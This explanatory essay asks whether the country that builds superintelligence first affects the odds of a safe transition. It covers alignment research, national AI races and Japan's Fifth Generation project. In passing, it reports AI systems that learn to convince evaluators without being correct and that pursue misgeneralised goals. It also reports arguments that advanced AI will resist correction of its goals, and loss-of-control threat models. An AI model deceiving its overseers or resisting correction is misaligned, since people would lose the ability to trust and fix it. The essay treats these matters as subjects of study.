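# Whether it matters for safety which country builds superintelligence first

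## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who expect one to be built disagree about whether the world is more likely to come through safely if the first is American, Chinese or Japanese, the usual candidates. The disagreement dates from when only a few hundred people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and it now shapes government policy.

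Artificial general intelligence (AGI), sometimes called strong AI, is a system that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. It is the milestone before superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

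The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design better machines, which would design still better ones. This is called the "intelligence explosion" or, in older writing, the "singularity". The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument formal in *The Singularity* (2010). His version depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. If the gains halve each time (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. Chalmers thought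 diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but doubted that they would set in so early. He pointed out that even among humans, small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design.

Friendly AI is the older term for an advanced AI deliberately built to have goals that are good for humanity. The technical work is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Alignment is a weaker requirement than friendliness, because an aligned system would pursue terrible goals if its designers intended them.

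Alignment is hard because developers train these systems rather than writing their goals in by hand. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. According to the report, alignment in general remains an open scientific problem.

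A safe transition is the arrival of superintelligence without human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They treat malicious use, where a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, as a separate category. A government that used an obedient superintelligence to crush its opponents would fall into that category, because some humans would still be in control.

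### The argument, and the step it leaves out

The original case for caring about the country is short:

1. Deliberate work on friendly AI raises the odds of a safe transition.
2. Countries differ in how much of that work their AI developers do, because their research cultures differ (the shared beliefs, incentives, funding and working habits of their researchers).
3. So the odds of a safe transition depend on which country is first.

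The conclusion does not quite follow without a further assumption, that the first superintelligence would shape most of what happens and later ones would have much less effect. Suppose five countries built superintelligence within a few months of one another and none could stop the others. The least careful of the five might then determine the outcome, and the order in which they finished would hardly matter.

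One reason the first system may settle a great deal is that, as Chalmers noted, an AI with certain values will tend to build successors with the same values. The goals of early systems may therefore carry through to superintelligence. He also considered an AI that greatly values creating still smarter AI. If that system comes first, an intelligence explosion may well be inevitable, but if it comes later, other advanced systems may be able to block it.

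The more common reason is power, specifically a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than being able to threaten destruction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a further condition, a point beyond which the leader can keep or widen the lead indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what this might look like with the example of the Conquistadors and the Aztecs.

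Even a nuclear monopoly may not have been enough for the United States to dominate the world in 1945, the nearest historical case to one country building superintelligence first. Commenters debated this under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by using its few atom bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Another commenter answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

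A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and Paul Christiano observed in the same thread that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of total output. A state starts from a much larger base than a firm, so it needs a smaller multiple. But Christiano's wider point applies to states too. He thought a very fast jump in capability, especially a surprising one, could give a decisive advantage, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

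*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, perhaps by finding that power's submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence impenetrable. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. If AI instead turns out to be an ordinary transformative technology, being first is worth rather little. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison may have won that race, and he got rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity.

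How much it matters which country builds superintelligence first depends heavily on how quickly AI advances. A lead of months might be decisive if capabilities jump suddenly. If they spread gradually, a careless country could do damage whether or not it got there first.

### From the Singularity Summit to West Point

In the 2000s, only a small community discussed superintelligence. Chalmers wrote that the discussion had largely taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at workshops of the Singularity Institute. The institute was an independent organisation that had published a book-length web document, *Creating Friendly AI*. Chalmers recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he first came across the word "singularity" in 1997, on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website.

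More than 800 people attended the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, according to Myers's report for Forbes, *Machine Intelligence* (2009), but most were there to listen. The programme, *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists two speakers from the Singularity Institute, as well as Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Ben Goertzel of Novamente, who had published *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009) that July. So few people work deliberately on friendly AI that a country's share of the work can depend on where a handful of them live.

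Chalmers spoke at that summit, and a remark about national rivalry has gone under his name ever since: if the singularity is not American, it will be Chinese. It got about in roughly that form after he appeared on the podcast *Philosophy Bites* in May 2010. His own written version, in a footnote to the 2010 paper, is more careful. Chalmers had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States Military Academy, and the question came up whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI of human level or above because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it likelier that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race. By this reasoning, he went on, advanced AI would carry risks from the standpoint of the US government, but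 "the risks of Chinese AI+ (say) would be far greater". (AI+ is his label for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.)

Chalmers was reporting the view of a group at West Point, and the "(say)" shows that China was an example rather than a forecast. The group was weighing dangers to the United States, which is a different fear from the one in the friendly AI argument. Nothing in the passage suggests that Chinese researchers would be less careful than American ones, or that an American system would be less likely to escape human control.

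The West Point version of the question is the one that spread. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), an army major's master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College, examined superintelligence as a military revolution. Rendall and colleagues record that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* lays out the reasoning behind such proposals before attacking it: superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, the United States could not tolerate an adversary having that advantage, and therefore the United States must build it first. President Donald Trump has expressed the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

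People raise the same point against proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports the American Enterprise Institute's objection that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

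### The odds as a sum

A line of probability theory makes it easier to see what each side is claiming. If exactly one country is first, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{c} P(\text{first in } c) \times P(\text{safe} \mid \text{first in } c)$$

In words: for each country, take the chance that it is first, multiply by the chance of a safe transition given that it is first, and add up the results. A joint project between countries would need a row of its own. Here is an example in which every input is invented:

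| Country | Chance of being first | Chance of safety if first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.600 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Japan | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.776 |

Moving 0.10 of the probability from China to the United States, which leaves the United States at 0.85 and China at 0.14, raises the total by 0.01. Raising China's safety figure from 0.70 to 0.75 instead adds 0.012. Raising the safety figure by 0.05 in all three countries adds 0.05.

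Moving some chance of being first from one country to another changes the total by the amount moved times the gap between their safety figures. Here the gap is 0.1, so even certainty that the United States will be first brings the total only to 0.8. For somebody who puts China's safety figure at 0.3, the same ten points change the total by 0.05. Two people can therefore agree on who is ahead and still disagree about whether it matters, because they disagree about the size of the gap.

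The example is also slightly unrealistic because it holds everything else fixed. Suppose the United States gains its ten points by hurrying, which makes its developers less careful. If the American safety figure falls from 0.80 to about 0.788, the whole benefit is lost. If China hurries in response and its figure also falls, the world is worse off than before.

### What location could change

A country could affect these figures by influencing how carefully its developers work. The original argument was about this care, which includes whether developers look for misaligned goals, what they do if they find them, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a launch.

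Which country builds superintelligence first could also affect how much time the builder has for safety testing. A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend months on testing and still be first, while a developer two weeks ahead has to choose between testing that long and being first. A developer with a long lead might still not use it for testing, and Rendall and colleagues fear that the effort to be first will set off a race to the bottom on safety practices.

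The question is also about whom the system serves. The online essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be?* predicts that power in a future under the Chinese Communist Party would stay concentrated in one or a few leaders, and argues that a pluralistic society has a better chance of improving its moral ideas over time.

Care and time mainly affect the risk of losing control. Whom the system serves mainly affects the risk of harmful use by a government, which the sum above mostly leaves out. Under that sum, a lasting dictatorship with an obedient superintelligence counts as a safe transition, provided that humanity survives and humans remain in charge. Many people who want their own side to win have that outcome in mind, and they would need a second sum that uses the chance of tolerable government instead of the chance of safety. The two concerns also interact, because a government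 can only misuse a superintelligence that obeys it. Anyone who thinks alignment will almost certainly fail everywhere therefore has little reason to care which country builds superintelligence first.

"Where" is ambiguous too. The computers can be in one country and the company registered in another, while the government able to command the company may be in a third. Imagine a company that is registered in the United States, employs researchers in London, and trains its system in a data centre on the Persian Gulf. The habits that make for careful work are mostly those of the researchers and their managers. The state hosting the data centre can cut the power or seize the machines. The US government may be able to give the company orders, but it may not be able to enforce them abroad.

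Goertzel made a similar distinction in 2009 about his own project with Xiamen University. He insisted on releasing the code openly so that the Chinese government would not be its exclusive owner, and wrote that he was not much concerned about where the core programming team was located if a diverse international community understood the code. Command matters most in determining whom a system serves, and it comes in degrees. A government might be one customer among many, a regulator that could forbid a release, or the outright owner of the company.

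## Does deliberate work on friendly AI make the transition safer?

The original argument starts from the claim that deliberate work on friendly AI raises the odds of a safe transition. This would be false if very intelligent machines turned out friendly without anyone trying, or if no effort could make them friendly. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) cites a defender of each view. Mark Waser thinks friendliness is essentially inevitable, because greater intelligence has gone with greater cooperation in both evolution and human history, and because cooperation benefits those who cooperate. Hugo de Garis, who ran the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University in China, thought in 2005 that friendliness was essentially impossible. He put the odds that a vastly superhuman mind would care about human welfare at close to zero, citing the way people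 exploit less intelligent creatures. He thought humanity could avoid building such a mind or merge with machines before the gap in intelligence grew too wide.

If either man is right, neither the developer's care nor its country affects the risk of losing control. Waser's view fits badly with experiments so far on trained systems, such as the agent that kept going to where its coin used to be, although he could answer that those systems were not very intelligent. Nobody designed the humans in De Garis's analogy to care about cattle, but developers have at least some say in what an AI system cares about. The analogy is therefore good evidence that indifference is the default, but much weaker evidence that it is unavoidable.

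### A small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, made the best-known case for the position in between, that friendly AI is possible but nobody will build it by accident. He gave a fairly full version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Yudkowsky (2006) asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny circle, all biological life fits into a slightly larger circle around it, and the rest of the map is every other possible mind. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

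People tend to miss this because every powerful intelligence they have met was human. The chapter cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects insisted that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake, though less strongly.

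A mind unlike ours can be dangerous without being hostile. In a summary of his views that Econlib published in 2016 with replies by the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky used the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate people, but it could turn their atoms into paperclips. Caplan agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems will very likely protect themselves, gather resources and guard their existing goals against change. If he is right, a system with slightly wrong goals will resist correction about as hard as one with terrible goals.

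In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and rewarding them when people are happy. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky objected that this would seem to work while the machine was weak, because it could only get smiles by doing things people like. A superintelligent machine could satisfy its learned goal far better by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard disputed the analogy, and by then he had changed the design so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. But the objection applies to more than smiles, because testing a system while it is less intelligent than its developers doesn't establish how it will behave once it surpasses them.

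Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divides the work into three problems. The system has to keep its goals while it rewrites itself, somebody has to choose something worthwhile for it to do, and somebody has to design goals that do not wipe out humanity as a side effect. He considered the last the hardest. The standard he set for keeping goals stable is also severe. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he asks for a guarantee that survives a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification corrupts the goals with probability $p$, and nothing ever repairs the damage, the chance that they survive $n$ modifications is

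$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, they have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion steps. Raising that to 90 per cent requires an error rate of roughly one in ten billion per step.

Much depends on the assumption that nothing repairs the damage. Yudkowsky's earlier *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes a system that could recover from its programmers' mistakes, including mistakes in its ultimate goals and in the philosophy behind them. It also proposes a "controlled ascent", in which the AI holds off on rapid self-improvement while the programmers catch up. A developer who can build these features does not need to be perfect at the start, but someone has to build them deliberately.

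Yudkowsky wrote that building an AI that wipes out humanity is easier than building a friendly one, because a developer can try designs until something works, without knowing why it works. More computing power makes this easier still, but he thought it did not help at all with friendliness. If he is right, a government that buys more chips to get ahead would improve its chance of building superintelligence first without making the result any safer.

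In his review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015), who worked with de Garis in Xiamen, grants that this line of argument has some logical foundation. But he says it shows only that a terrible outcome is possible, while its supporters talk as if it had shown that one is likely. He also thinks the danger is specific to AI that maximises a reward, and that other kinds may not share it.

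Goertzel has a point about likelihood. Developers don't choose designs at random, so the size of a target on a map of all possible minds doesn't settle the odds. Today's leading systems learn first from a huge amount of human writing, which must put them nearer to the human circle than a random design would be, at least in how they behave. But Yudkowsky's 2006 description of how catastrophe could happen fits present practice uncomfortably well. He imagined researchers who keep adding methods that work without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and who believe that it will be friendly anyway. He wrote that this mistaken belief is what kills people, and that not knowing how to build friendly AI isn't deadly if you know that you don't know.

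### "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?"

In 2004, Yudkowsky answered a question he was occasionally asked, about what would happen if terrorists built an AI. He replied that the solar system would end up tiled with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which he ironically called much more worrying than tiling it with smiley faces. He said he would worry about terrorists after he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, because "the outcome is exactly the same" and the researchers were far more likely to build it first.

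The reply concerns al-Qaeda rather than countries, but it also applies to a rival government. If that government's engineers build a superintelligence without knowing how to give it the goals they choose, everyone will die, so the engineers will neither get the world they want nor impose their ideology on the rest of humanity. The same is true of engineers with admirable values. Until someone solves this technical problem, the builders' politics will not affect the result.

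He then supposed that the terrorists were good enough to solve the technical problem. They keep all of al-Qaeda's morals, but they are cautious, have studied decision theory and evolutionary psychology, and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some mistake they cannot see. One of them asks what advice they could give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin that future. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The only advice he might take is advice he would also want them to take.

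Yudkowsky thinks they would arrive at roughly his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. The programmers build a system that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and that acts where those wishes agree. It has to include everybody, since neither side could persuade the other to include only its own people. The programmers don't write in any political or religious programme. He returned to this point in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where the good builders don't write in libertarianism, socialism or anything else they happen to think is a good idea.

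So incompetent builders produce the same disaster in any country, and those who are both competent and humble might also produce much the same system wherever they work. The remaining case is the competent builder who lacks humility. Yudkowsky calls him Dennis, a man who thinks he ought to own the world outright. Yudkowsky sets all such projects aside before asking whether the remaining builders would have anything to fight about, and even then he says he doesn't know.

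He could dismiss Dennis in 2004 because he expected people careless enough to choose foolish goals to botch the engineering too. That assumption no longer looks safe. Companies now train systems that follow instructions fairly well most of the time, without the deep theory he thought necessary. If those methods keep working on stronger systems, a government could have an obedient superintelligence without ever doubting its own wisdom. His reply therefore better addresses the fear of losing control to a foreign machine than the fear of a foreign government controlling one. For the risk of losing control, a builder's nationality is at most a clue to how careful the builder is.

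### Openness as an alternative

Goertzel thought that international openness would do more for safety than the choice of a country. Under *Will China Build AGI First?*, a commenter asked whether the planned "China Brain" project in Xiamen would make any provision for niceness. Goertzel answered that it would use OpenCog, his own software, with a motivational framework based on Joscha Bach's work. He said this would give the researchers a systematic way to handle friendliness, but no absolute guarantee. The Xiamen laboratory's director thought friendliness was hopeless, while Goertzel, its chief collaborator, thought it could be worked on, and the laboratory's location explains neither opinion.

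Goertzel and Pitt later argued that openness might be safer because many readers find mistakes that a few would miss, and outside theorists can criticise the particular design instead of arguing about friendliness in general. They also argued that secrecy protects a project less than it seems to, since someone may subvert its leadership, an outside power may seize it by force, or a member may defect and take the work along. They distrust any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, even if its members are truly good people.

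They admit that a malicious group could use the public code to build something terrible. They reply that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorists make little use of it, mostly because the people who join terrorist groups can seldom turn published science into working machinery. They concede that nobody can say how far this protection extends, and they do not claim that openness solves every problem.

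This case was stronger for the software of 2012 than it is for the AI of 2026. A programmer can read OpenCog's source code and find the faulty line. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, consists of billions of numbers, with no readable line that specifies its goals. Outsiders benefit from being able to test and study the model, but they can't check it the way Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. The reassurance about terrorists is also weaker now, because adapting a finished model takes much less skill than building a system from published research.

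Goertzel and Pitt also treat location as relevant. They argue that if some governments broke an international ban, development would move from the cooperating countries to "rogue nations". The ban would slow the work somewhat, but it might also make the first builder less likely to care about ethics. This is the original argument with rogue states as the careless party. Goertzel and Pitt advised developing AGI and its ethics together and soon, before computing became so powerful that people with little interest in ethics could build AGI by brute force.

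### Good intentions with present methods

Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic. Goertzel recalls that in the early years of the Singularity Institute, enthusiasts thought Yudkowsky might announce a solution any day, but that he became more and more impressed by how hard the problem was. By 2025 he had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems will end up wanting. They conclude that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like the present ones, it will kill everyone, however good the builder's intentions.

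On this view, the chance of a safe transition is close to zero whichever country builds superintelligence first. The useful effort would be to stop building it, and the only difference between countries that would matter is how willing each was to stop.

Most researchers who worry about catastrophe give less extreme numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported odds of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far more. It followed a public argument set off in September by the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous as developing AI, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Other researchers at Anthropic gave similar warnings, so they apparently do not think that the company's considerable effort on alignment has settled the matter. But someone who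 gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance still gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of avoiding it, and can believe that more work would raise that chance.

### A survey about the builder

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 specialists at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, DC, whether the risk depends on who builds the system. They adapted their method from studies in which climate scientists give numerical judgments about the effects of aerosols, and asked everyone the same set of questions with individual follow-ups. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) presented the first results in a magazine, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) is the journal version.

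Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. They were asked how likely a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a private for-profit company. Passing the test means holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human.

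Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly". Four experts put the chance of a bad outcome above 60 per cent no matter who built the system. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The rest thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Part of the disagreement may be because some mainly feared the AI itself and others the people who would control it. Respondents who fear misuse have reason to distinguish an army from a group of volunteers, while those who fear the AI have to consider which of them would test it more carefully.

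The four pessimists may not be the same four respondents who saw no difference. Someone who answered 90, 70 and 65 per cent would be very pessimistic but would still care a good deal about who came first. The choice between builders depends on the gap between a person's own answers. Most respondents had a gap, so the survey gives modest support to the original argument.

It is weak support, though, because it rests on only 21 opinions. AI Impacts also warns in *AGI-09 Survey* that people who attend such a conference are probably a selected group, unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive. The survey compared types of organisation, not countries. The United States was the only state among the options, and respondents weren't asked whether a Chinese company would be more dangerous than an American one. The results are compatible with a large difference between an army and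 a company but a negligible one between companies from different countries.

### What kind of effort would help

Goertzel and Pitt thought developers could not guarantee that a system would be friendly, but might make a friendly one significantly more likely than not, and they proposed nine ways to do so. One is to teach the system ethics in stages as it develops. Another is to keep the early rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved, which resembles Yudkowsky's controlled ascent. A laboratory in any country could adopt either, though going slowly is harder for one that is afraid of losing a race. Nobody has been able to try these proposals on a superintelligence.

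The kind of safety work matters as well as the amount. Training on human feedback is meant to make systems do what people want, but in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, it made them more convincing without making them correct more often. Two developers might spend the same amount and report the same excellent test score, even though one had changed little except the score. This is the problem with Hibbard's smiling faces on a smaller scale. It also makes it hard to compare countries by their number of safety researchers or the size of their safety budgets, because neither figure shows which kind of work was done.

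If AI systems could do useful alignment research, more computing power would mean more researchers, and Yudkowsky's claim that computing power does nothing for friendliness would be wrong. That could narrow the gap between countries. A country with chips but hardly any alignment specialists, which looks like the most dangerous combination, could use some of its chips for alignment research if its government or companies wanted to. But the automated researchers would need failures they could measure, and a superintelligence that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave would show no such failures beforehand.

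### From effort to a difference between countries

Even if deliberate work helps, it does not follow that the country matters. Three things have to be true together. The effort has to work, developers in one country have to do more of it than developers in another, and the ones who do less must be unable or unwilling to copy the results in time. A crude formula shows how the conditions combine:

$$\text{gap in safety} = k \times (e_A - e_B) \times (1 - m)$$

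Here $k$ is how much the best possible effort would add to the chance of a safe transition, $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of that effort that the leading developers in countries A and B actually make, and $m$ is the fraction of the difference that B makes up by copying before it launches its system. Because the terms are multiplied, the gap disappears if $k = 0$, $e_A = e_B$ or $m = 1$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible effort on friendly AI would raise the chance of a safe transition by 30 percentage points. Country A makes 80 per cent of that effort and country B makes 50 per cent, but B closes half the gap by copying A. The chance of safety is then 4.5 percentage points higher if A is first than if B is (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045). If A's chance of being first rose by ten percentage points at B's expense, the overall chance of safety would rise by 0.45 points, or by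 0.9 points if B copied nothing.

Waser, de Garis, and Yudkowsky and Soares in effect set $k$ near zero, for three incompatible reasons. Goertzel and Pitt in effect set it higher. No experiment on a weaker system can settle its value for a superintelligence, although a long record of methods that kept working as models grew stronger should count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. The efforts $e_A$ and $e_B$ are those of developers, not nations. If two companies in the same city differ more in effort than the average American company differs from the average Chinese one, knowing the company is more useful than knowing the country.

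Copying is easiest when a developer publishes its method. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky allowed for a fairly hopeful case in which other researchers learn from the first success at building friendly AI and repeat it, because most of them do not want to build the unfriendly kind. Repeating it takes time, and rivals must be willing to spend computing power on safety during a race. If AI systems improve gradually over several years, a good method has a fair chance of reaching every serious developer. If one system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few weeks, only the methods its builders were already using will matter.

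## How did earlier forecasts based on national research culture turn out?

Observers have at least twice expected a country to develop advanced AI first because of its research culture and government funding. In the early 1980s the country was Japan, and in 2009 Ben Goertzel thought it might be China. Both forecasts came from people who knew the country's researchers personally, and neither proved very accurate.

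### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the late 1970s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided that its national computing projects should do original research instead of trying to catch up with foreign technology. A committee spent three years and well over a hundred meetings choosing what to build, according to a summary by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, relayed in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982 at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo. Its name referred to four earlier generations of computers, which had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very dense integrated circuits, but the fifth would differ mainly in how it worked.

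An ordinary computer carries out a list of instructions in order. ICOT wanted a machine that drew conclusions from facts and rules, an approach called logic programming. Suppose a programmer enters the facts that Kenji is Yuko's father and Yuko is Aiko's mother, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If asked for a grandparent of Aiko, the machine infers that Kenji is one. The planners wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make between 100 million and a billion such inferences per second. They also hoped people could talk to it in ordinary language and program it without special training.

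ICOT started with Prolog, a logic programming language from Europe. Prolog tries one rule at a time and backs up when a rule leads nowhere, which suits a single processor. To let hundreds of processors work at once, Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a language in which a program never backs up once it has picked a rule. This made the work easier to divide, but it removed some of the automatic searching that had made Prolog attractive. Furukawa considered Ueda's language the project's most important achievement.

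Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* that the project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. The government paid for everything. Cusumano (1989) reports in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* that MITI had proposed roughly twice as much and expected companies to contribute, but they declined. Eight manufacturers lent researchers at the government's expense, but only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, seemed at all keen.

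### The alarm abroad

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was a leading builder of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment in a narrow field such as chemistry or medicine. In 1981 he praised the Japanese project in a keynote speech in Tokyo. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it, according to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book arguing that Japan, which had few natural resources, had no choice but to dominate the computer industry, and could become the world's leading industrial power by doing so. They called for a large American project in response.

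Garvey thinks Feigenbaum was using Japan to raise money for American AI, which had lost much of its military funding in the 1970s after researchers promised too much. Whatever his motive, American companies then set up a research consortium called MCC, with a budget of about $70 million a year, and the US Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative, at $600 million over five years. Britain spent $500 million on its Alvey programme, and a European programme called ESPRIT spent $1.5 billion. The three public programmes together had about six times the budget of Japan's, though much of the European money went to other kinds of information technology.

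The forecast that Japan would lead therefore helped Japan's competitors get funding. Garvey also argues that the forecast misdescribed the project, which involved basic research and no plans for commercial products. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led ICOT, similarly told Creative Computing (1984) that if short-term benefits were the aim, individual companies could handle them without a national project.

### What the project achieved

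ICOT built most of what it had promised. By 1992 it had parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, running an operating system that its researchers had written from scratch in their own programming language. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* also describes a program for proving theorems and another for legal reasoning, and reports that some problems ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

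Foreign researchers came to Tokyo in June 1992 to evaluate the results, and most of those who spoke were sympathetic. Shapiro (1992) compared the workshop to psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, because member after member of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up and urged them to keep ICOT open. Criticism from this group is therefore stronger evidence than its praise. Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications had shown only that the approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on the artificial setting, in which people developed applications they did not need. Hervé Gallaire, who had run a similar laboratory in Europe, wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never believed in the grand plan but had expected to see somebody using the technology by the end.

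Tech Monitor reported that most of the manufacturers in Japan's Fifth Generation project had built one-off prototypes and never put them into production. MITI, the trade ministry, made the software free, but it ran only on ICOT's own machines, so it was of little use until someone paid to convert it. The ministry admitted that it had not produced computers that could solve problems by reasoning as people do.

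### Why it fell short

One explanation is that ICOT was wrong to build its own hardware. According to Furukawa's summary, chip capacity quadrupled every three years, or grew about a hundredfold over ten years ($4^{10/3} \approx 102$). Ordinary computer makers could use each improvement as it arrived. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, David Warren of the University of Bristol observed that commercial processors already ran Prolog as well as ICOT's earlier single-user machines, and thought that commercial multiprocessors might soon come close to its parallel machines.

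The choice of logic programming was risky too. Cusumano reports that an American panel that visited in the 1980s worried that ICOT was not directly addressing other promising approaches, including neural networks. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks running on highly parallel hardware, so ICOT was right about parallel machines but wrong to choose logic programming for them. But the American and European programmes also put a lot of their effort into expert systems.

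Warren put more weight on organisation. He thought nobody could plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases and hardware deliverables. By its own account, ICOT planned each stage in detail only when the previous one ended. It also replaced Prolog when the language proved unsuitable. It seems to have been flexible about methods but much less so about its overall goal. Most of its staff were on three-year loans from companies, and Warren's understanding was that ICOT could not choose most of them.

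This problem was not unique to Japan. MITI had been organising joint software projects since 1966, and Cusumano describes most of them as embarrassing failures. But he found that Japanese companies were doing well with their own software projects, so the trouble may have come more from the arrangement between the ministry and the companies than from how Japanese engineers worked. In Texas, MCC's member companies did not always send their best researchers either, and by 1988 only about 30 per cent of MCC's researchers came from them.

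The rival programmes are the best evidence against a cultural explanation, such as deference or rigid planning, for Japan's failure to build intelligent machines. The United States, Britain and the rest of Europe failed too, and by the end of the 1980s the boom in expert systems was over everywhere. Cusumano judged that Strategic Computing was progressing more slowly towards its targets than ICOT, except on parallel hardware. Garvey complains that American computer scientists later called the Japanese project a failure without holding their own to the same standard.

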